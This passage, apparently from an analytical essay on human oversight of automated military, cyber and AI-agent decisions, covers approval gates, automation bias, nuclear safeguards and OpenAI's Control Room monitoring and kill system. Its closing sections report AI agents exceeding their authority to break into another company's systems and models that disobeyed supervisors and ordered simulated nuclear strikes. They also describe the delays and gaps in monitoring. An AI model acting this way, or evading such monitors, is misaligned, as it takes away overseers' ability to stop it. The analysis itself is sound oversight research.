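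They point out that the final step of an attack may take less than a second, but also that most operations advance at human speed, through many steps at which a defender could notice and stop them. Together, these points suggest that catching intruders early reduces the need for an automatic response at the end. This is less reassuring if AI systems carry out the earlier steps too, because the whole operation could then be over before a person had looked at the first alert.

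### Blocking and striking back

Much of the disagreement about automatic cyber defence disappears once we distinguish blocking traffic on one's own network from attacking someone else's computer. Blocking doesn't require knowing who the attacker is or what they want. After the 2008 intrusion, which an infected flash drive started, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide without ever establishing who was responsible. System administrators already have authority to protect their networks, so Feaver and Geers doubt that blocking needs any special pre-delegation.

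Going outside one's own network is harder to justify. They describe a range of responses, with stricter conditions as the possible harm increases.

| Response | When Feaver and Geers would allow it |
|---|---|
| Discard hostile traffic before it arrives | During an attack, even if the attacker is unknown |
| Ask the foreign country's police and administrators to stop it | Preferred when there is time and they will cooperate |
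| End only the hostile program on the attacking computer | For the most serious attacks, such as tampering with critical infrastructure |
| Shut the attacking computer down | If the gentler options are impossible, after weighing the harm to others |
| Retaliate on a significant scale | Only after positively identifying the attacker |

The threshold formula gives similar results. If blocking a harmless connection is a tenth as bad as letting an attack through, a defender should block any traffic that is more than about 9% likely to be hostile. If wrongly disabling somebody else's computer is 20 times as bad as letting the attack continue, the threshold for disabling it is about 95%. A defender who is 90% sure that the traffic is hostile should therefore block it but not disable the other computer. Retaliation takes more evidence, because the defender must also identify who sent the traffic.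 If the defender is only 60% sure of that, the chance that retaliation would hit the right party for a real attack is 54%.

American practice has been cautious even at home. In 2011, when federal officials wanted to remove the Coreflood malware from infected computers, they first had to notify the users and get their authorisation. Careful legal work like this rarely happens in real time, so most cases involve no split-second decision to delegate to an automatic defence.

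Blocking can also be harmful when other people depend on the network, as the hospital disconnections showed. Wrongly blocking a payment system or emergency line could do more damage than a precise strike on one criminal's server. An organisation usually has a better right to disrupt its own service than a stranger's. The location of an action is a useful guide to who bears the risk, but it does not determine how bad the disruption will be.

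### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

If two countries both allow automatic counterattacks, each one's defence can set off the other's. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals to prevent this, published in September 2026 by two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that China and the United States should give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Even if the country attacked correctly traced the attack to its rival's system, it might be unable to tell whether the rival had ordered it.

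Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. The long arguments over the American directive suggest he is right to worry, since a single government has struggled to agree on what its own phrase means.

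Both proposals focus on attacks where a mistake would do the most harm, and leave ordinary network defence free to act quickly. Spying is a harder case for both. Feaver and Geers point out that an intruder must spy on a network before attacking it, and that the victim has to treat spying on a sensitive military system as a possible first step towards war. An AI system that only gathered information from a nuclear command network might comply with a ban on attacks and still cause the alarm the ban was meant to prevent.

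Jiang's remaining proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell another that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other treated it as deliberate.

This may not work well. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls in February 2023 about a Chinese balloon over the United States. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An exchange between automatic systems could be over in minutes. A call also proves little by itself, because a government that had attacked on purpose could claim the attack was an accident.

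A hotline could still help after the first exchange, when people are deciding whether to escalate. A caller's message is more believable if the caller's systems then visibly stop. The hotline would be least useful to a government that had allowed its machines to retaliate before anyone answered a call.

Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals when they appeared, but the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on later that month is similar to Jiang's hotline. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the arrangement has no enforcement or verification. She compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other, and doesn't regard it as arms control.

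### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" as a way for commanders to be responsible for actions that happen too fast to supervise. It is modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

The commander would prepare the document with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. They would run the system through many simulated situations, slowing down a fast cyber defence or speeding up a months-long undersea patrol so that people could follow each decision. The document would set out what the system can do, the conditions it may operate in, the missions and limits the commander has authorised, and who is responsible for what. It would also require records for a later review. A commander who had received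 misleading or partial information could not properly be held responsible, just as a patient's consent is doubtful if the doctors left out something important.

This goes well beyond Eisenhower's instructions, which commanders could not rehearse against thousands of simulated attacks. It would also suit the choice of mode on a ship like Stark, where somebody has to decide before a missile appears. The less controversial uses Devitt suggests include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and automatic responses to cyberattacks.

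Devitt admits that the medical precedent is weaker than it first appears. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is extremely difficult to discuss every situation in enough depth beforehand. She answers that machines can be restricted to a few well-understood functions and won't reconsider the agreement. But reconsidering is sometimes the right response to a situation that the planners did not foresee.

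The two cases also differ in consent, because a patient signs for risks to their own body, while a commander signs for what may happen to other people. In reply to a related objection, Devitt points out that commanders also risk legal responsibility and lasting guilt. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't give the people in the line of fire any say.

According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. An advance control directive can't meet that demand, because it is meant to govern periods when nobody can intervene. Militaries might answer that the demand would rule out defences against the fastest missiles, and that sailors would die as a result.

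Devitt opens with the philosopher Peter Asaro's requirement that whoever verifies a target must have enough time to deliberate, and she hopes to meet it by moving the deliberation earlier. Planners can decide in advance which kinds of target are legitimate, but not whether the object now on the screen is one. The US Navy knew without any simulation that airliners were not targets, but the crew of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to work out whether the aircraft in front of them was an airliner. A document signed months earlier could only have told the crew, or a machine in their place, which signs to check.

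## Does human approval keep an AI system's actions under control?

The manager who gets an alert at three in the morning and approves a network shutdown is there to catch the AI system's mistakes. To do that, the manager must be able to disagree with the system and act on that disagreement. This requires time to review the proposal, enough competence to understand it, information from outside the system, and freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, the log will still record a human's approval, but that approval gives little protection.

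### What an approver needs

In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by an AI system called Lavender. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that the officers often served as a "rubber stamp", although the system made errors as much as 10% of the time. An officer who approved every target at that pace would approve 180 an hour, up to 18 of them wrongly. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

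Giving approvers more time doesn't help if they see only the information the system used. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. An intelligence analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the planners missed the note, and the military's systems did not share data with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It is unclear how much AI contributed, since planners with an old map could make the same mistake. But an approver who saw only the target entry could not have known about the note. Palantir, which makes the targeting software, has since changed it to re-check the underlying intelligence before recommending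 a target. That should catch some outdated entries, though the same system still does the checking.

Approvers also have to understand what they are approving. A programmer can read a proposed change to a database, but an office manager who gets the same request can only judge whether it sounds reasonable. Requests get harder to judge as AI systems take on work their users could not do themselves.

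An approver can have everything else they need and still not be free to refuse. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Its reason was that a crew that stops to judge each order might not carry out a proper one. But a crew that may not refuse can only check that an order is authentic, so it can't stop a mistaken one. Officials can also face subtler pressure to approve, because they would have to explain rejecting a true warning but could blame the machine if they approved a false one.

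### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which people made every decision and still nearly acted on a false report. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

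Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the error and called off the operation.

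Boarding the ship would have been authorised but mistaken. The commanders could presumably have refused, but the evidence in front of them gave them no reason to. More approvals would have added almost nothing if everyone relied on the same report. The report's standard format also hid that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts failed to mention uncertainty long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

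CNN based its account on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations to board. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but the boarding never took place, so this is a guess about how China would have reacted.

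Keating says the CNN report leaves unclear how the error came to light, which is the most important gap. If a routine check caught it, the safeguards worked, though late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

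### How readily do people follow a machine?

Automation bias leads people to overlook a problem because a machine didn't flag it, or to follow a machine's bad advice despite better available evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, and half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid sometimes made mistakes, but the instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Students with the aid followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time.

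Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
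|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so an employer who tested approvers only on such cases would learn very little about how well they catch errors. Experience helped a lot when the suggestions were wrong, but the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

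Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI system described as either highly competent or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected how much people relied on the advice.

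The experiment had a preregistered design and a large sample, so the pattern is probably real for the general public. Trained officers with lives at stake may behave differently. The study also compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it can't show what a training course would do. But the result is a reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI will make approvers more careful.

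A second approver may not help much either. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in another flight-simulation experiment. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. As with the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a second honest person looking at the same screen may make the same mistake.

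### Trusting the machine too little

People also reject good advice from machines, and at an action gate this causes missed actions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. People seem to lose confidence more easily in a machine that makes a mistake than in a person who does.

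Radiologists can make this mistake too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between those predictions and their own judgement, which both came largely from the same image. As a result, AI assistance did not consistently improve their diagnoses. Dratsch's radiologists may have trusted the machine more because it had just been right ten times in a row. Whatever the reason for the difference, approvers can err by trusting an AI system either too much or too little.

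*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combinations tended to gain when the person was more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate.

This is an argument against adding an approver to every system. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which ten are wrong, and an approver catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the good ones. The approver stops five wrong actions and blocks about 50 good ones, which is worthwhile only if allowing a wrong action is at least ten times as bad as blocking a good one. That would be true of a missile strike, but not of filing emails. Most of the pooled experiments measured overall performance, which doesn't account for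 how bad each kind of error is, so they provide little evidence about gates that exist to prevent a rare disaster.

### Agents that keep asking

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, can ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic warned in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that constantly clicking "approve" can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

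In 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were fine. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic knew how many of the bad requests users had refused. Still, someone who has just approved a dozen harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and little reason to read it closely.

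Doctors have developed the opposite habit of overriding software warnings about dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reports that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But repeated prompts seem to teach people to give the same answer each time, whichever one is usually correct.

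The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask less often. Someone who spends ten seconds on each of 100 requests a day spends about 17 minutes in total. If only five of those requests matter and the agent asks only about them, the person can spend more than three minutes on each in the same time. Anthropic did something similar by letting Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network. In the company's own use, this cut the number of approval requests by 84%.

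Someone has to decide which actions need approval. OpenAI trained its web-browsing agent, Operator, to ask the user before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. In OpenAI's tests in early 2025, the agent asked in about 92% of the cases where it should have. It didn't ask in the other 8%, so the user's care in reviewing requests made no difference there. A sandbox doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in this way, but it is cruder, because it treats deleting a scratch file the same as deleting a month's work if both files are inside it.

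### Approving beforehand or stopping afterwards

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Being on the loop is reasonable for programming, where people can usually restore the previous version of a file, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends money.

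Stopping also works across a whole company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity to Control Room, and the job's next request to run the model fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI hopes to eliminate it.

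If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers cannot run until it is back. This makes it fail-safe. A false stop mainly delays OpenAI's research, and OpenAI handles its customer-facing models separately. A hospital or a power company might not be able to accept such stops, because people may depend on the system that stops.

The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. As of September, staff paused the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to The Next Web (2026). With both delays, an agent could keep going for an hour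 before the 35 seconds began. The monitoring model can shorten this considerably by pausing the job automatically, but then the decision to stop is no longer made by a person.

Pausing when uncertain is a sensible use of the threshold formula, because pausing a research job does much less harm than letting an attack continue. But a pause cannot undo an email that has been sent or recover data that has been stolen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, therefore combines monitoring with safeguards that act earlier, such as sandboxes and blocks on certain outputs.

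People can also be slow to stop an action after they learn that it has gone wrong. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. This was a human error that did not involve AI. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigation's account of a voice on the radio saying, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. By then, the order could protect only other aircraft.

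### Why keep the person?

One reason to require human approval is accountability. If a named officer has to approve a strike, that officer can be questioned afterwards, and knowing this beforehand can improve the decision. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. However, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. An approver with 20 seconds and one screen is in that position. Accountability is fair, and likely to be useful, only if it extends to the people who decided how much time and information the approver would get.

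People may also have information that the system lacks. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether the threat is real. Petrov used that kind of knowledge when he doubted that a war would start with five missiles. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made better diagnoses when they had patient information that the AI system had not used. This advantage will shrink as developers give AI systems more context, and it disappears if the approver sees only the machine's summary. AI can also give the approver useful information. Agahi suggests using it to spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor, which would give officers a specific reason to question a warning.

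The remaining reason is that waiting for a person leaves time for contradictory evidence to arrive, even if the person notices nothing. The Chinese ship was a slow target, and preparing to board it took long enough for somebody to look at the original intelligence. An extra hour would probably have done little harm even if the report had been true, because the ship would still have been at sea. But a hospital that waits an hour during a real ransomware attack may lose its records.

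## Which nuclear safeguards carry over to AI systems?

A soldier can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it. Few refuse, but a bad order still has to get past many people before it does its full damage. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automating a military removes those people layer by layer. He looks to nuclear command for safeguards because nuclear-armed states have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a few people.

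### Orders that nobody can refuse

Torges describes a military as a network that breaks large orders into small ones. The order "Take and hold this island" becomes, several levels down, an instruction to steer one ship to a particular place. The network depends on people at each level obeying the level above, though they keep a little discretion and, in extreme cases, can refuse a clearly unlawful order.

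Automation starts at the bottom of this network. Under the "loyal wingman" approach, the pilot of one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone can then coordinate the others, so the nearest human moves up another level. Eventually, one person might command an entirely automatic force. The commander could use this force to stage a coup, and a hacker who took over the controls would command all of it. The machines could also cause a disaster themselves, by mistake or by pursuing aims their owners never intended. Torges expects the danger to grow long before this extreme, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

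Suppose a bad order has to pass through five people, each with a 20% chance of refusing it. It gets through about 33% of the time. If obedient machines replace four of them, it gets through 80% of the time. But if each person also wrongly refuses 1% of proper orders, five people block about 5% of them and one person blocks 1%. Automating the chain of command therefore makes it a gate that blocks fewer proper orders but lets more bad ones through.

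Real soldiers share training, information and fear, so their refusals are not independent and protect less than the 33% suggests. Torges acknowledges that the military expects independent judgement only in very narrow circumstances. Nuclear forces had given up much of this limited protection without AI, as the Air Force's discharge of Major Hering showed.

### What commanders accept and what they resist

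Torges sorts the nuclear safeguards into three groups. The table sets them beside nuclear examples and the failures they address.

| Group | Aim | Nuclear example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Coded locks and authenticated launch orders | Unauthorised action |
| Containment | One compromised person or machine cannot turn the whole force | Forces split among submarines, bombers and missile fields | Any failure, by limiting its size |
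| Soundness of command | Somebody besides the commander checks the order itself | Refusal on narrow grounds, such as illegality | Mistaken action, and misuse by the commander |

He expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their control against hackers and machines that don't follow commands. Soundness of command, however, constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it. This fits Wellerstein's observation that almost every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a single head of state.

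Coded locks strengthened the President's control over generals and admirals, who resisted them for decades. Their resistance seems to contradict Torges, because locks belong to the first group, but people tend to welcome checks on those below them and resist checks on themselves. Similarly, a company may gladly pay for controls that stop its AI agents from disobeying it, but be much less keen on controls that stop it from giving those agents bad instructions.

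There can be unselfish reasons to resist a second decision-maker. If a president with five minutes to decide needs someone else's agreement, a proper order may come too late. This objection is stronger for an automated force that acts in seconds, at least in defence against a fast attack. It is much weaker for an invasion or a planned strike, where another hour of discussion would do little harm.

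Integrity of command also has limits that matter more for AI. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with advance authority necessarily has the ability to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down. The same is true of an AI system that can issue orders in its owner's name. If a machine turns "suppress the air defences in that sector" into hundreds of smaller orders, each order can be genuine even if the plan as a whole is far from what the commander wanted. Authentication carries over well as protection against impostors, but not against bad judgement by a machine in the middle of the chain.

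### Reviewing the whole nuclear system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold periodic, independent *fail-safe reviews* of its nuclear weapons and related systems. Reviewers look for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use, and for practical ways to fix them. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists coded locks, physical safety switches and the two-person rule among the measures involved.

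Congress ordered a new American review in 2022. The European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* records that the law required the Secretary of Defense to commission an independent study of safety, security and reliability, so the study covered both "always" and "never". The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress.

A government can hold such a review without negotiating with anyone, which is a large advantage when arms control talks are stuck. Other countries benefit too. Avin and Amadae observe that the United States might lose the most if Russia's nuclear command system malfunctioned. Experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan have joined workshops on the idea, although attending commits a government to very little.

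In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier fail-safe reviews, namely that systems behaved largely as their designers intended, that adequate testing was possible, and that human judgement was central to decisions. She doubts that any of these assumptions still holds once AI supports intelligence analysis, targeting and advice. Developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

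A system with a human in the loop still needs a review. One concern that came up in NTI's (2025) interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology was that human involvement might be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. The false report about the Chinese ship is a non-nuclear example.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the risk is lower, because armed forces are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give such decisions to anyone or anything else. These are good reasons to doubt that a government will soon let AI order a launch. They answer Williams less well, because a leader who refuses to delegate the decision may still read a summary that AI helped to write. A review could establish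 how often this happens, which neither side can do from public evidence.

Review findings are mostly secret, and governments can ignore them. Reviews can also be slow to have an effect. The Kirkpatrick committee reported in 1992, but American submarines did not get coded control until 1997. AI developers could release and replace several generations of models in five years.

### Which computers have to be trusted?

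A reviewer has to decide which parts count as belonging to a nuclear system. Avin and Amadae use the computer security term *trusted computing base*, which means all the protection mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy. For nuclear deterrence, they include in it every critical system whose failure or takeover could stop a proper launch, hide a real attack or permit an unauthorised launch.

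Avin and Amadae worry about launch computers, but also about satellites that relay images, simulators that planners use to test strategies, and networks that bring news to officials. These outlying systems get less security scrutiny than the core systems and are more likely to use AI. Some also serve conventional forces, so an enemy might attack one without knowing that it has a nuclear role, and the victim might interpret this as an attack on its nuclear weapons.

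Avin and Amadae argued in 2019 against using machine learning in these systems. Security practice ordinarily limits what a computer can do and what can reach it, but an autonomous system needs many functions and many sources of data to handle complex situations. Engineers also cannot inspect what a trained model has learned as fully as they can read the rules in a conventional program, and an adversary can craft inputs that reliably mislead the model. At the time, years of research had produced no robust solution.

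They therefore advise governments to keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command and the sensors that serve it. For conventional intelligence systems, they would accept a careful assessment of benefits and drawbacks, unless the system also has a nuclear role. They allow machine learning for some kinds of monitoring. Using AI to watch for network intruders fits this advice better than using it to judge whether missiles are coming.

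Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to show how a compromised outlying system could lead to an unauthorised launch. They are more convincing about the effects of doubt. A government may make reckless threats if it does not know its systems have been damaged, or strike early if it wrongly suspects damage and fears losing its weapons.

Excluding AI entirely also has a drawback if AI could detect an attack that people would miss, or recognise a false alarm sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is more permissive, offering principles for bringing AI into nuclear organisations while treating humans as the most essential part of command and control. The lack of nuclear data supports the stricter view. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a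 nuclear one.

The idea of a trusted base carries over to ordinary AI better than the ban does. In the hospital example, the base includes the login that proves the manager's identity, the software that raises the alert and the phone that delivers it. A secure login protects very little if an intruder controls the alert.

### Many small actions instead of one

Feaver and Geers note that the American military has always prepared for nuclear war without fighting one, apart from the bombs dropped on Japan, while its networks are under some form of attack almost all the time. An AI agent's gate is also used often, so a company can measure how often it fails and adjust it. The nuclear lesson that a gate has to be right without practice therefore applies less to AI agents.

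But a low failure rate is less reassuring when actions are frequent. If agents take a million actions a day and one in a million is badly wrong, the company should expect one bad action a day. That may be tolerable if the action is a reversible edit, but not if it is a payment to a thief. The nuclear lesson therefore applies more strongly to actions that nobody can undo. Good results on routine work are also weak evidence about a rare disaster, just as peacetime data are weak evidence about a nuclear crisis.

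A nuclear launch has one obvious point of no return, whereas an AI agent may reach several in an afternoon, although most of its steps can be undone. Requiring approval is most useful before those points, while a record of changes and a way to reverse them can handle much of the rest. These points can be hard to find because several reversible steps can together have an irreversible effect. For example, deleting one of three backups does little harm if the others survive, so a gate that checks each deletion separately might allow all three.

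### A system with aims

Unlike a warhead, or a fire that reaches the warhead's strong link, an AI system may be working towards a goal. If a gate stands between the system and the result it was trained to achieve, it might look for a way around the gate.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents exceeded their authority and broke into another company's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment on 12 language models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and ordered simulated nuclear strikes. The experiment shows that a command to stop doesn't physically prevent a model from acting, though it doesn't show how often models would disobey in real use.

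The numerical safety limits for warheads transfer badly to AI systems because they concern accidents, which don't adapt to the safeguard as an AI agent might. Safeguards against disobedient people are a closer parallel. Coded locks were useful because they did not depend on the goodwill of whoever held the weapon, whereas a written instruction forbidding an action works only if the agent follows it.

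AI also merges jobs that nuclear command kept apart. One system might notice a problem, recommend a response and carry it out. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano describe AI agents changing from analysis tools into parts of a team that increasingly direct the team's work.

If the same AI system supplies both a warning and the evidence for it, an approver cannot check the warning against independent evidence, which is how the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were exposed. The gate therefore has to be outside that system and have some information that did not come through it. A confirmation step inside the agent may catch slips, but the same bad judgement can produce both the proposal and the confirmation.

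### Copies that fail together

The two-person rule assumes two people, and two copies of one AI model are closer to one person signing twice. This is another case of the common-cause problem. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the wider danger "algorithmic monoculture". When commanders rely on the same models, they lose the differences in thinking that let one of them notice what the models missed.

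Containment matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons because many sites can run copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one model to protect their networks, and it misclassifies a routine software update as an intrusion. If each hospital's system can act alone, all 1,000 might disconnect on the same morning. In New Mexico, ambulances could go to the next hospital, but here the next hospital might be disconnected too. Separate buildings and managers would not help, because the fault would be in the model the hospitals shared.

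The shared network at F.E. Warren was a milder version of this problem. Avin and Amadae recommend redundant sensors that detect different physical phenomena, so that one fault or trick is less likely to affect them all. The equivalent for AI is a check that works differently, such as a fixed spending limit or a person with a separate source of information. A model from another company may be only partly independent if both companies trained on similar data.

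One advantage of copies is that once engineers find a fault, they can correct every copy with the same update, whereas an army has to retrain its officers one by one. However, whoever can send that update can also change every copy at once. This makes the update system a single point of failure of the kind Torges describes, even with no general at the top, so it needs a gate.

### Software that keeps changing

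A warhead can stay in service for decades with the same basic design. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, contrast the slow development of nuclear weapons with the rapid advance of AI, which may make rules out of date before governments finish negotiating them. Feaver and Geers had the same worry about advance authority for cyber operations, because the rules may no longer fit once the technology changes.

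Frequent model changes weaken any lesson that relies on approving a design once. If a government reviews a system every five years and its supplier changes the model every three months, 20 versions pass between reviews. Even an excellent test of the first version may provide little evidence about the last. This strengthens the case for reviews, but periodic reviews aren't enough. Some of the gate's checks have to happen when a new version enters service or an existing one gets new permissions.

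A company can revoke an AI agent's access within seconds if it has built the means to do so, while missile codes can take many hours to change. Releasing authority too early is therefore less dangerous with software than with missiles, provided that somebody notices the problem and the agent's earlier actions are reversible.

The people responsible for the gate are also different. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI and compete to be first. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that governments and international organisations set and enforce the rules for AI, and that developers provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that others can monitor and halt. In nuclear operations, states have primary responsibility because they control the arsenals. A defence ministry that buys an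 AI model may control its own approval procedure but not know about recent changes the supplier has made to the model.

### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust the comparison. Most AI agents do tasks where failure would only be a nuisance, and safeguards as strict as nuclear ones would block a lot of useful work to prevent these failures. Feaver and Geers conclude that even cyberattacks on a country do not pose the always/never dilemma, because they don't threaten its existence.

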